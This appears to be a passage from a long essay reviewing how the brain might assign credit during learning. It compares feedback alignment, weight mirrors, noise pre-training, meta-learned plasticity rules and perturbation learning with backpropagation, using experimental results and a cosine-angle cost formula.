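Byrnes's position is compatible with the brain assigning credit poorly. Byrnes thinks that training several layers of real neurons at once is complicated at best and possibly impossible, and the random mixing stage may be how evolution got around this. A very wide layer with fixed random weights will contain some useful combinations by luck, and a crude rule can then train the single layer after it. This is compensation in the strict sense, since inherited wiring makes up for a weak learning rule. But the wiring is completely general, so it would help with algebra as much as with anything else.

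### Recordings of teaching signals in cortex

Credit assignment in the brain may be better than Byrnes fears. The main evidence is the brain-computer interface experiment from Mark Harnett's laboratory, described earlier. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, January 2025 preprint) gives the details. ("Vectorized" means that each neuron gets its own signal instead of a share in one broadcast.) In each of six mice, the team split the chosen neurons at random into two equal groups. Activity in one group, P+, turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, while activity in the other, P−, turned it away. A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target, which the team set so that the mouse's untrained activity would reach it about half the time. Late in two weeks of training, the mice succeeded on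 80% of trials, mostly by quieting the P− neurons.

To look for teaching signals, the researchers recorded each neuron near its cell body and, almost simultaneously, further out along its main dendrite. Large events at the cell body usually come with large ones in the dendrite, so they fitted a line to this relationship and measured how far each dendritic event lay above or below it. A dendrite that is more active than expected from its cell body is probably receiving some input of its own. In all six mice, the dendrites of P+ neurons were relatively active when the error was shrinking and relatively quiet when it was growing, while P− neurons showed the reverse. If the brain broadcast one signal to all neurons, dendritic activity relative to the cell body should have moved the same way in both groups whenever performance improved.

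In a second set of mice, the team suppressed the signals by using light to switch on inhibitory neurons that quiet the outer dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and late in training these mice succeeded on only 56% of trials, which was not reliably better than chance.

The result is important but limited. The average gap between the groups was only about 0.15 standard deviations, though a small bias could add up over thousands of events. The light also cut the rate of events at the cell bodies by nearly 80% in these mice. The researchers recalibrated the task to the lower activity so that it started out equally hard, but a mostly silenced patch of cortex might learn badly for other reasons.

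The signals also differ from those in backpropagation because they tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues think the signals might fit target propagation equally well, a family of algorithms that gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. They don't know where the signals come from, but candidates include other cortical areas, neuromodulators such as dopamine, and local circuits.

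Perhaps the biggest gap is that nobody has shown that the dendritic signals change synapses. They might instead help the animal act in the moment. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, a study of mouse frontal cortex, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) separated movement errors that led the animal to correct itself from errors that did not, and found distinct activity in the outer dendrites that was specific to the corrections. This activity looks more like a signal for fixing the current movement than one for learning from the mistake, though it could be both.

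Matching dendritic signals also appeared in neurons that had no effect on the display but whose activity correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons, the output-like neurons that drive it. But neurons with correlated activity may simply share inputs, so this doesn't show that the brain had worked out how much each contributed to the display.

Mice can quickly learn to control the activity of a single neuron. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, the activity of one neuron in motor cortex controlled how quickly a reward moved towards the mouse. Across 78 sessions with 10 mice, performance improved markedly within the first 40 trials, which took about seven minutes. Changing all synapses at random and keeping what works should take much longer in a network the size of a cortex. However, a mouse might also succeed by trying patterns of activity it can already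 produce, which wouldn't need precise credit assignment.

### Circuits that could come close to the gradient

Theorists have meanwhile become much better at designing circuits that approximate backpropagation without weight transport. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. In most, a neuron keeps its ordinary activity and its error in separate compartments, so that each synapse has both available locally. In some models a compartment holds the error itself, which an experiment like Harnett's could detect. In others the synapse computes the error from two other signals, so recording from a single compartment would not reveal it. Failing to find error signals in a brain area would therefore not rule out error-driven learning there.

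*How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) addresses an objection to most earlier models, which is that somebody had to design the learning circuit. Its network has a forward stream, which carries the input upwards, and a feedback stream, which carries errors back down. There are four sets of connections, one within each stream and one in each direction between them. All four start random and change by the same kind of local rule, which multiplies the signal arriving along a connection by a signal that other connections bring to the receiving neuron. Feedback alignment, by comparison, keeps its feedback weights fixed and assumes that each forward neuron already has a matching feedback channel.

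If the streams become well enough aligned, the change to each set of forward weights is approximately

$$\Delta W \approx H\,\Delta W_{\text{backprop}}, \qquad H = \bar{V}\bar{V}^T$$

where $\bar{V}$ holds the connections from the feedback stream onto the forward neurons. (This leaves out the learning rate, a gradual decay of the weights and the effect of silent units.) A matrix multiplied by its own transpose can stretch or shrink a step, or cancel parts of it, but can never turn it against the gradient. So the network should still learn, only at different speeds in different directions.

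Liao and colleagues tested this on seven sets of images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small colour pictures, their network classified 51.9% correctly, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for feedback alignment. It narrowly beat backpropagation on six of the seven sets. But these were small, simple networks, and 50% on CIFAR-10 is far below what larger image networks achieve. Liao and colleagues proved that the connections between the streams come to match, but not that the feedback path as a whole will align with the forward one. The two paths usually aligned in their simulations, but a run with four hidden layers diverged. The cortex is much bigger than anything they tested, so the main question is whether the method scales.

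*A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (Brandt, Haider and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment over time. To learn a sequence, a standard network stores its past activity and passes errors backwards through it, which neurons have no obvious way to do. The paper's model neurons instead respond partly to how fast their input is changing, which gives a rough forecast of the errors to come. In the simplest test, a chain of two neurons started with weights of the wrong sign and had to learn to imitate another such chain. It succeeded only when its feedback weights could learn too, rather than staying fixed. It learned faster when the feedback weights were exact copies of the forward weights, because learned feedback weights have to be trained as well.

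These models make it much harder to argue that neurons can't do anything close to backpropagation. They don't show that the cortex works this way, and even if it does, the strong-learner view would still not explain how little data people need. Artificial networks already use the exact gradient and still learn from far more words than a child hears, so if the brain only approximates their learning rule, its data efficiency must come from something else.

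They also leave a role for evolution. Liao and colleagues had to try 64 combinations of learning rates for the four sets of connections and keep the best, and one set generally needed to change about four times as fast as the forward weights. Their networks also did best when the feedback stream had five to eight times as many connections as the forward one. In a brain, evolution would have had to find those settings, but they are only a handful of numbers, which would work equally well for recognising faces and for learning algebra.

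## Can good starting weights make up for an inexact error signal?

Evolution could easily pass on a few well-chosen learning rates, but starting weights would take far more information to pass on. They could make up for a poor error signal by matching the feedback paths or by leaving little to learn, and researchers have tried both in artificial networks. How impressive their results are depends on how much an inexact signal impairs learning without good starting weights.

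### The price of a wrong angle

Training moves a network through the space of its possible weights so as to reduce the loss, the number that measures its total error. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the loss at the current weights. The steepest way down is $-\mathbf{g}$, and backpropagation takes it. An approximate rule moves in some other direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the steepest one. Suppose that the loss is smooth, which means that its slope can't change faster than some fixed rate $K$ as the weights move. A step of length $s$ then reduces the loss by at least

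$$s\,|\mathbf{g}|\cos\theta - \frac{K}{2}s^2$$

The first term is the gain if the slope stayed the same all the way, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. Short steps gain little and long ones overshoot. The best length is $s = |\mathbf{g}|\cos\theta / K$, which guarantees a gain of

$$\frac{|\mathbf{g}|^2}{2K}\cos^2\theta$$

A rule at angle $\theta$ to the exact gradient makes $\cos^2\theta$ times as much guaranteed progress per step as the exact gradient does, so it needs about $1/\cos^2\theta$ times as many steps. One factor of the cosine comes from pointing partly the wrong way, and the other from having to take shorter steps. A fairly imprecise rule needs few extra steps, but the number grows rapidly as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The rule needs 1.2 times as many steps at 25 degrees, twice as many at 45, 4 times at 60, 33 times at 80 and about 130 times at 85.

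The shorter steps matter because a learner that keeps the step length suited to the exact gradient has a guaranteed gain proportional to $2\cos\theta - 1$, which reaches zero at 60 degrees. The rule that changes all synapses at random and keeps the changes that work does far worse. With 10,000 synapses, its expected alignment was 0.008, which implies about 16,000 times as many steps as backpropagation.

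These factors compare worst-case guarantees, and a real loss may be easier to minimize than the worst case. They also count steps, not examples. With a bad angle, a learner that can reuse examples mostly needs more computation, while one that sees each example only once needs more data. A good angle also does not ensure good learning, as *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) points out, citing earlier work.

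The formula also assumes that the angle stays below 90 degrees throughout training, but a consistent bias can prevent this. For example, a single weight $w$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ has gradient $w$ and a best value of 0. Suppose a faulty rule always uses $w - 0.5$ instead of the gradient. At $w = 10$ it uses 9.5, which is nearly exact, but it stops at $w = 0.5$, where the loss is still 0.125 and more training can't reduce the loss further. Random errors of the same size would average out over many small steps.

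Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, has some protection against this. Its weight changes are proportional to the output error, so they stop if the network gets every example exactly right. But networks rarely do that on hard tasks, and feedback alignment can then settle where its average weight change is zero but the true gradient is not.

### Random feedback on small and large tasks

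On easy problems with plenty of data, feedback alignment is almost as accurate as backpropagation. A two-layer network that Cheon and colleagues trained with feedback alignment classified 97.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for backpropagation.

Networks trained with an inexact error signal do worse than those trained with backpropagation when data are scarce. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, trained five-layer networks on digits one example at a time. Networks trained with backpropagation began to learn at once, while those trained with feedback alignment needed about 2,000 examples before they learned effectively. They then trained networks of the same design on only 250 examples of handwritten characters from five categories. Accuracy reached about 70% with backpropagation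 and about 25% with feedback alignment, compared with 20% for guessing.

The price also rises with the difficulty of the task. The standard hard test is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment performs well on small image sets and far below backpropagation on ImageNet, according to a comparison in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026). A year later Akrout and colleagues showed how large the gap was, using two standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers. The figures are the percentage of ImageNet test pictures that each network got wrong:

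| Learning rule | 18 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 30.1 | 22.9 |
| Kolen–Pollack (learned feedback) | 29.2 | 23.9 |
| Weight mirror (learned feedback) | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| Sign-symmetry (feedback shares only the signs) | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| Feedback alignment | 97.4 | 98.9 |

With feedback alignment, the error signal stayed more than 80 degrees from backpropagation's in most layers. A weight change is the error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so for any one example the weight changes differ by the same angle as the error signals. The formula therefore implies that those layers need at least 33 times as many steps as backpropagation. The networks had hardly learned by the end of training.

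Both methods that nearly closed the gap let the feedback weights learn. The weight mirror works by noise. From time to time the network stops learning its task, and one layer of neurons fires at random, with activity $\mathbf{x}$ that averages zero. The next layer responds with roughly $\mathbf{y} = W\mathbf{x}$. Each feedback synapse then changes in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends, and the average of that product is

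$$E[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{y}^T] = \sigma^2 W^T$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the transpose that backpropagation needs, apart from a constant factor. No synapse has to report its strength, because the noise reveals it. A gradual decay of the feedback weights clears away their random starting values.

The other method adapts an idea that John Kolen and Jordan Pollack published in 1994. If a forward weight and its feedback partner always receive the same change, and both shrink by a fraction $\lambda$ at each step, the difference between them is multiplied by $1 - \lambda$ at each step, whatever their starting values. Akrout and colleagues found a circuit in which each synapse can compute its own change from signals that already reach it. The forward and feedback paths have to use the same learning rate and decay.

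The weight mirror kept the error signal within 25 degrees of backpropagation's in every layer. Within that range, the formula gives at most 1.2 times as many steps, which fits the results in the table well. Networks can evidently get an accurate signal without weight transport, but these networks did so by adjusting their feedback throughout training, not by starting with good weights.

More recent results are mixed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* lists product feedback alignment, a 2024 method by Li and Benna. Its best version reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the 18-layer network, compared with 69.7% for backpropagation. Predictive coding, in which neurons adjust their activity to reduce prediction errors before their synapses change, now comes close to backpropagation in networks of about 15 layers on a reduced version of ImageNet. Some versions match backpropagation on small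 images but use about 100 times as much computation.

Learning rules with simple feedback still perform much worse than backpropagation in deep networks. One such rule, direct feedback alignment, sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix for each. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested it in a 32-layer network divided into 16 parts that each learned on their own. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, it was right 15% of the time, compared with 68% for backpropagation. Their improved method reached 50%. It gives each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the final output from that layer's activity, and uses the helper's slopes as feedback. In AlexNet, an older and shallower network, the improved method matched backpropagation on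 the same pictures.

The helper networks are not much use as a model of neurons, because each computes exact gradients internally, which brings back weight transport on a smaller scale. But Lin and colleagues' explanation for the gap is useful. A hidden neuron's true effect on the output depends on which downstream neurons are active, so the correct feedback changes from one picture to the next. A fixed feedback matrix can't adjust to these changes, and the mismatch gets worse with each layer between the neuron and the output.

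*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the error signal varied in far fewer independent directions under feedback alignment than under backpropagation. Feedback alignment therefore explored only a small part of the space of possible weights. This resembles the consistent bias described above, because a rule that never moves the weights in some directions can't make the improvements that lie there, however many steps it takes.

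### Aligning the weights with noise before any data

If feedback alignment wastes its early experience on acquiring a usable error signal, the obvious remedy is to acquire one beforehand. In their 2024 work on random noise, Cheon and colleagues did this without using any data. They started from a small network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, random forward weights and fixed random feedback weights. The procedure was:

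1. Set every input to a random number from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Pick one of the ten output categories at random and treat it as the right answer.
3. Compute the error and change the forward weights by ordinary feedback alignment.
4. Discard the example and draw a new one, 500,000 times in all.

The loss falls noticeably even though the inputs and answers are unrelated. An untrained network gives some categories much higher probabilities than others for no reason, and the best response to random answers is to give every category the same probability. Training gradually removes these arbitrary differences. The corrections pass through the fixed feedback weights and partly align the forward weights with them, by the same process as when a network learns a real task.

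The angle between each hidden unit's forward and feedback weights began at about 90 degrees and fell during the noise training until it levelled off. Throughout the later training on digits, it stayed smaller than in a network that had no noise training. Noise training did not move the forward weights towards the feedback weights when it came after the digit training.

The prepared network then learned from 5,000 images of digits much faster than one trained with plain feedback alignment. Cheon and colleagues call its speed comparable to backpropagation's, though their statistical test found a clear difference. They tested final accuracy on several image sets, with networks of two to five layers. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten categories.

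| Images | Layers | Feedback alignment | With noise first | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50.5 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 20.2 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 24.3 |
| STL-10 | 2 | 36.2 | 41.0 | 42.7 |
| STL-10 | 5 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 42.6 |

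With two layers, the noise removes most of the gap on every task. With five layers, it still recovers 11 of the 13 points that feedback alignment loses on CIFAR-10, but only 5 of the 16 points lost on CIFAR-100. Cheon and colleagues say the gap widens with depth partly because the early layers are hard to align, and they consider the problem unsolved. They tested only fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Even backpropagation does badly in such networks, scoring at most 54% on CIFAR-10 in their tests, compared with 92% in the 32-layer network that Lin and colleagues used. A method that matches backpropagation in these networks can therefore still fail in networks where depth helps.

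The noise also left the forward weights with fewer independent dimensions, which biased the network towards simple solutions. After training on 1,600 images, the gap between its performance on those images and on new ones was smaller than without the noise. The prepared network also did better on shifted, rotated or resized digits, and adapted faster to two other image sets, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters. The noise contained no information about any of these tasks, so the inductive bias it provides is weak but general.

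Findings by Boeshertz and colleagues suggest that the same kind of restriction may do harm in deep networks, though the researchers measured the dimensions of the error signal, not of the weights.

Spontaneous activity in an embryo's brain could serve as the random inputs, but the network also needs a random target at its output, a circuit that compares this target with what the network produced, and a working feedback path to carry the difference back. An embryo with all of that working already has most of the machinery for learning from errors, and the origin of that machinery still needs explaining. Training on noise first also reduces the need for data more than the need for computation. The 500,000 noise examples took as much processing as the later training on digits, which went through 5,000 images 100 times. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, however, the noise usually saved at least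 as much computation as it used, because the network then needed much less training on real images.

### One good alignment at the start

A later paper from the same laboratory leaves out the noise and sets the alignment directly. Cheon, Bae and Paik (2025), in *One-Time Soft Alignment Enables Resilient Learning without Weight Transport*, chose random feedback weights $B$ and then built the starting forward weights from them:

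$$W = B^T\cos\theta_0 + R\sin\theta_0$$

Here $R$ is a matrix of new random numbers. At $\theta_0 = 0$ the forward and feedback weights match exactly, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated, as in ordinary feedback alignment. The feedback weights then stay fixed, while the forward weights learn and drift away from them.

With a perfect match at the start, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much better than with ordinary feedback alignment and not reliably different from backpropagation's. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, since there were only ten networks per method and the p-value was 0.082, but any difference is probably small. Accuracy improved as the starting angle shrank and then levelled off, so a roughly aligned network did about as well as an exactly aligned one. The cosine formula predicts this pattern, since going from 80 to 45 degrees removes most of the penalty and going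 from 45 to zero removes only the last factor of two.

Networks with ordinary feedback alignment became hard to train as they grew from two layers to ten, while aligned networks remained trainable at depths similar to those backpropagation can train. In a second test, with 100 to 50,000 training images, ordinary feedback alignment failed on the smallest sets and the aligned networks did not. Both tests measured accuracy on the training images, so they show that good starting weights let a crude rule fit a small set of examples, but not that what the network learns carries over to new ones.

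This is nevertheless the cleanest evidence that starting weights can compensate for a missing feature of backpropagation. The alignment contains no knowledge about pictures, and it did not need renewing during training. But when the forward and feedback weights match perfectly, feedback alignment behaves like backpropagation, at least at first, so alignment can usually do no more than remove the disadvantage of an inexact signal. The data gap that remains even with an exact signal needs another explanation.

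### Starting weights from an outer loop

Meta-learning uses an outer loop to search for starting weights, feedback weights and learning rates that work well together, whether or not the resulting updates resemble backpropagation. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2020) built such a system in *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity*. It is the closest thing in machine learning to a test of the strict compensation view.

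Within one simulated lifetime, the network sees an input and produces an output. Feedback weights then carry the correct answer, or the error, directly to the hidden layers and shift the activity of the units there. Each forward synapse changes by a local rule that uses only its own strength $w$, the activity $a$ of the sending unit and the activity $b$ of the receiving unit after the feedback has arrived:

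$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(ab - b^2w)$$

This is Oja's rule. It strengthens a synapse when both units are active, and its second term keeps the weights from growing without limit. The feedback weights never change during a lifetime. At the end of each lifetime, the network is tested, and the outer loop works out how each inherited quantity affected the result and adjusts those quantities before the next lifetime. The inherited quantities are the starting forward weights, the feedback weights, the rate $\alpha$ for each synapse and, in some tasks, the strength of the feedback to each layer.

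In one task, each lifetime presented points from ten new sine curves, and the network had to learn all ten. In the others, the network saw five images from each of five new categories, one at a time, and then had to classify further images from those categories. The images were either handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) or photographs (Mini-ImageNet). As controls, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar ran networks that could change only their output weights, and networks that learned by exact gradients within each lifetime. The table gives squared error for the curves and the percentage of wrong answers for the images. For the curves, each local-rule figure comes from the best-performing network, which had either two or three learning layers.

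| Task | Only output weights learn | Local rule | Gradient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, mixed order | 0.050 | 0.00051 | 0.00057 |
| Sine curves, one after another | 0.035 | 0.0016 | 0.069 |
| Handwritten characters, mixed order | 4.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Handwritten characters, one category after another | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 48.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

The comparison with the first column shows that the inherited feedback led to useful learning in the hidden layers. The local rule did about as well as gradient learning on mixed examples. It did better when tasks came one after another, because learning a new curve interfered much less with what the network had learned about earlier ones.

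The local rule's weight changes often pointed only weakly in the gradient's direction, and in some layers they pointed against it, so the rule did not reach that result by imitating the gradient. By the cosine formula, most of these steps would be nearly worthless. But the formula measures progress on the current loss in a single step, while the outer loop rewarded performance at the end of a whole lifetime, which also depends on not forgetting. A rule that aligns poorly with the gradient can therefore still learn well, provided that something has prepared the network to make good use of its weight changes.

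The outer loop used backpropagation to compute exact gradients through every step of each lifetime, over 20,000 lifetimes for the curves and 40,000 for the images. Each curve lifetime contained 12,800 points, for a total of about 256 million. Each image lifetime contained 25 pictures, so it took a million presentations before a network could learn five new categories from 25 examples. Evolution has no such gradients, and a search without them would presumably need many more lifetimes. The experiment therefore shows that some starting weights let a crude rule learn as well as gradient descent, but it doesn't show that evolution could find them.

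Several other details weaken it as evidence for the compensation view. In the image tasks, only the last two of eight layers could change during a lifetime, so the visual processing in the other six had to come from the outer loop. The new categories also came from the same collections as the old ones, and the new sine curves differed from the old ones only in height and timing. The outer loop therefore supplied a strong prior for a narrow family of tasks, which is more like a spider's ability to hunt than a child's ability to learn chemistry. Finally, on the curves, the gradient learner at first gained nothing from changing its hidden layers. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar made it competitive by starting it from the weights that the outer loop had found for the local rule. This gave a stronger baseline, but the two columns for the curves don't come from fully independent searches.

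The networks that learned best were worse at the start than networks whose hidden layers could not change. Another experiment took starting weights that suited fixed hidden layers, held them constant and let the outer loop develop feedback for the hidden layers, which produced no improvement. The starting weights that make a network useful at once seem to differ from those that make it a good learner, at least in these tasks. If the same is true of brains, species that are competent at birth would be less flexible as a result, and humans, who are helpless at birth, may have inherited weights that suit learning.

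### Inheriting a rule instead of weights

When an outer loop chooses the starting weights, the feedback and the plasticity rates together, it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for the result. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum criticize Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar for this, and designed their own experiment to avoid it. In it, networks began each lifetime with new random weights and feedback, and the outer loop could change only the learning rule, which was the same for every synapse.

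They offered it ten possible terms, each of which used only quantities available at the synapse, and penalised it for using many of them. After about 600 simulated lifetimes, three terms remained. In the notation of the two-layer network, with $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for the error signal in a layer, $\mathbf{h}$ for its activity and $W$ for the weights that lead to it from the layer before (whose signals have a subscript −), the rule is

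$$\Delta W = -c_1\,\boldsymbol{\delta}\mathbf{h}_-^T \;-\; c_2\,\boldsymbol{\delta}\boldsymbol{\delta}_-^T \;+\; c_3\left(\mathbf{h}\mathbf{h}_-^T - \mathbf{h}\mathbf{h}^TW\right)$$

The first term is ordinary feedback alignment. The second multiplies the error signals in two neighbouring layers. The lower layer's error is the upper layer's error passed through the feedback weights $B$, so their product is on average proportional to $B^T$. The second term therefore pushes the forward weights towards the match with the feedback weights that feedback alignment needs. Ordinary feedback alignment takes an extra step to get this information into the forward weights, because it has to go through the layer below.

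Adding this term to every layer of a three-layer network reduced the angle between the error signal and backpropagation's from 82 to 28 degrees in the upper hidden layer, and from 77 to 50 degrees in the lower one. By the cosine formula, the number of steps needed falls from about 52 times backpropagation's to 1.3 times in the upper layer, and from about 19 times to 2.4 times in the lower one.

The last term, a version of Oja's rule, helps in a different way. On its own, it improved accuracy substantially while hardly changing the angles. It makes the units in a layer respond to different features of the input, without using any error signal, which gives the output layer more useful inputs. Like the local rule in Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's networks, it improves learning without bringing the updates closer to the gradient. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum point out that its benefit therefore isn't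 limited to catching up with backpropagation, and they found that it also sped up gradient learning in networks with badly chosen starting weights.

With all ten terms available, accuracy after 250 examples rose from near feedback alignment's 25% towards backpropagation's 70%, and the three-term rule did about as well. The network started from random weights, so none of this improvement came from inherited knowledge. Three coefficients made up most of the loss from random feedback, and they are not specific to letters. This makes it harder to argue that a crude error signal would force evolution to wire the brain in detail, because an inherited learning rule would be a much simpler fix.

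Like Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's experiment, this one used exact gradients in the outer loop. That weakness is less serious here, because a search over a handful of numbers doesn't need a precise signal. It is also uncertain whether real synapses could apply the rule, because the rule is local only if the same neurons carry both activity and error, perhaps at different times or in different dendrites.

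### Longer lifetimes and bigger networks

The transport-free methods that have come close to backpropagation on the full ImageNet task, such as the weight mirror, keep adjusting the feedback as the network learns. The demonstrations that rely on good starting conditions are all much smaller. Training on noise before data has worked on small images in networks of up to five layers, and one-time alignment has worked in somewhat deeper networks. Meta-learned starting weights have worked on a few hundred batches of points or 25 images.

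Lifespan may matter as much as network size, because alignment set at the start has to last through the learning that follows. In the networks of Cheon and colleagues, alignment gradually weakened without much harm during training. But a brain goes on learning for decades, and nobody has tested a one-time alignment for nearly that long. Even the weight mirror fell behind for a while on ImageNet, when the forward weights were changing fastest. If alignment wears off, good starting weights are not enough, and an animal also needs some way to renew the alignment.

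Meta-learning has its own difficulty with long lifetimes, because an outer loop that backpropagates through a lifetime has to go back through every step. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar needed about three days on one graphics processor for lifetimes of 400 steps. They suggest training on short lifetimes and hoping the result generalises to longer ones, or using evolutionary search instead.

Starting weights also can't solve problems of timing. Most of these experiments compute an output, pause, and then apply the error, which no brain does. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, simulated networks in which activity, errors and weights all change continuously. A synapse then learns only while its input and the matching error are present together. If an input lasts for a time $T$ and its error arrives late by $\Delta$, the useful part of the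 weight change is proportional to $T - \Delta$, and is zero once the delay exceeds the input's duration. On tiny images of digits, accuracy fell to about 70% when the input and error partly overlapped, and to 10%, the same as guessing, when they did not overlap. When errors travel back layer by layer, deeper networks accumulate more delay and need each input to last longer. An inherited match between forward and feedback weights would not help with this delay, although a synapse that kept a brief trace of its recent activity might.

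The lack of large-scale language experiments is a bigger omission. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* notes that product feedback alignment has no reported result at the scale of GPT models, and predictive coding has none on language. The gap between the amounts of data that humans and machines use is largest for language models, so the experiments that come closest to testing whether good starting weights can offset a crude learning rule do not yet cover the case that most needs explaining.

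## Innate circuits that leave few synapses to train

Inherited wiring can make up for a crude error signal without improving the signal. If the genome fixes most of a circuit, learning has to adjust only the remaining synapses, and a crude signal may be good enough for those. Flies and fish have circuits that seem to work this way, and the human cerebellum probably does too.

### What each plastic synapse costs

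The saving is easiest to calculate for learning by trial perturbation, in which the learner makes small random changes and sees whether performance improves. Suppose it changes $n$ synapses at once, and let $\theta$ be the angle between this change and the steepest way down the loss. A space of $n$ dimensions has $n$ perpendicular directions, and the squared cosines of a step's angles to all of them add up to 1. A random step favours none of the directions, so on average

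$$E[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{1}{n}$$

As explained in the previous section, guaranteed progress per step is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, so the learner needs about $n$ times as many steps as one that follows the exact gradient. This assumes the learner changes its synapses more when a trial makes a bigger difference. If it instead keeps or reverses every change in full, the number of steps rises by another factor of about 1.6, which is why the earlier figure for 10,000 synapses was 16,000.

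With 1,000,000 plastic synapses, trial perturbation needs about a million times as many steps as the exact gradient, and with 100 it needs about 100 times as many. Holding the other 999,900 synapses fixed cuts the expected number of steps about 10,000-fold.

However, the saving depends on which synapses stay plastic. If the 100 were chosen at random, they would hold on average only 1/10,000 of the gradient's squared length, so training them would give 10,000 times less progress, which cancels the saving exactly. Fixed wiring helps only if it suits the task so well that training the few plastic synapses gives most of the improvement that training all of them would.

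In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated how fast gradient descent and two perturbation rules train a network with one layer of weights, from $N$ inputs to $M$ outputs, to copy another such network. Weight perturbation adds noise to all $MN$ weights. Node perturbation adds noise only to the $M$ outputs, then changes each weight in proportion to its output's noise, its input's activity and the noise's effect on the error. The table gives the fraction of the remaining error that each rule removes per example in a large network, at the rule's best learning rate.

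| Rule | Dimensions of noise | Error removed per example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none | $1/N$ |
| Node perturbation | $M$ | $1/(MN)$ |
| Weight perturbation | $MN$ | $1/(MN^2)$ |

One of their simulated networks had 20 inputs and 25 outputs. By these formulas, removing nearly two-thirds of its error takes about 20 examples with gradient descent, 500 with node perturbation and 10,000 with weight perturbation. Werfel and colleagues found that the slowdown grows in direct proportion to the number of noisy dimensions, as the $1/n$ argument implies, and not just with the square root of that number, as an earlier analysis had concluded. They also point out that perturbing the weights one at a time doesn't help, because each weight then has to be tested separately.

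The difference between weight perturbation and node perturbation matters for brains because the penalty for node perturbation depends on the number of outputs, not on how many neurons feed them. A learner can therefore have a huge fixed network feeding a few trainable outputs without increasing that penalty. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) applies this to networks with a fixed core and a trained output layer. As the core grows, weight perturbation needs smaller steps or more averaging, while node perturbation stays closer to gradient descent.

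These formulas describe a worst case in which every direction matters equally, and real tasks are usually easier. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, trained a network with about 79,500 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Backpropagation reached 97.4% accuracy after 150 updates of 4,000 images each. Weight perturbation with batches of the same size reached about 96.8%, but only near the end of 450,000 updates. Needing 3,000 times as many updates is very inefficient, but far better than the worst case of 79,500 times. Weight perturbation also learned more slowly in deeper networks. After ten passes through the data, it scored 90.2% with one hidden layer and 73.1% with five.

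### The mushroom body

The teaching signal in the fruit fly's mushroom body has very little to determine. About 180 neurons carry information about smells to some 2,000 Kenyon cells, only a few of which respond to any one smell. The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons, some of which push the fly to approach and others to avoid. According to *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic*, an anatomical map of the region, each of the 20 types of dopamine neuron reaches only one or two of the 15 compartments mentioned earlier.

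The path from the nose to the Kenyon cells doesn't need training, even though its last connections differ at random from fly to fly. In *Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues (2020) found that flies can learn to associate even arbitrary, artificially produced input patterns with an outcome.

Learning takes place mainly at the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons. When a fly smells something new and then gets an electric shock, the smell activates a small set of Kenyon cells, and the shock activates dopamine neurons that respond to punishment. The dopamine changes the synapses of recently active Kenyon cells in the areas it reaches. This shifts the fly's response to the smell toward avoidance. If a smell activates 5% of the Kenyon cells, only about 100 synapses onto a given output neuron have to change.

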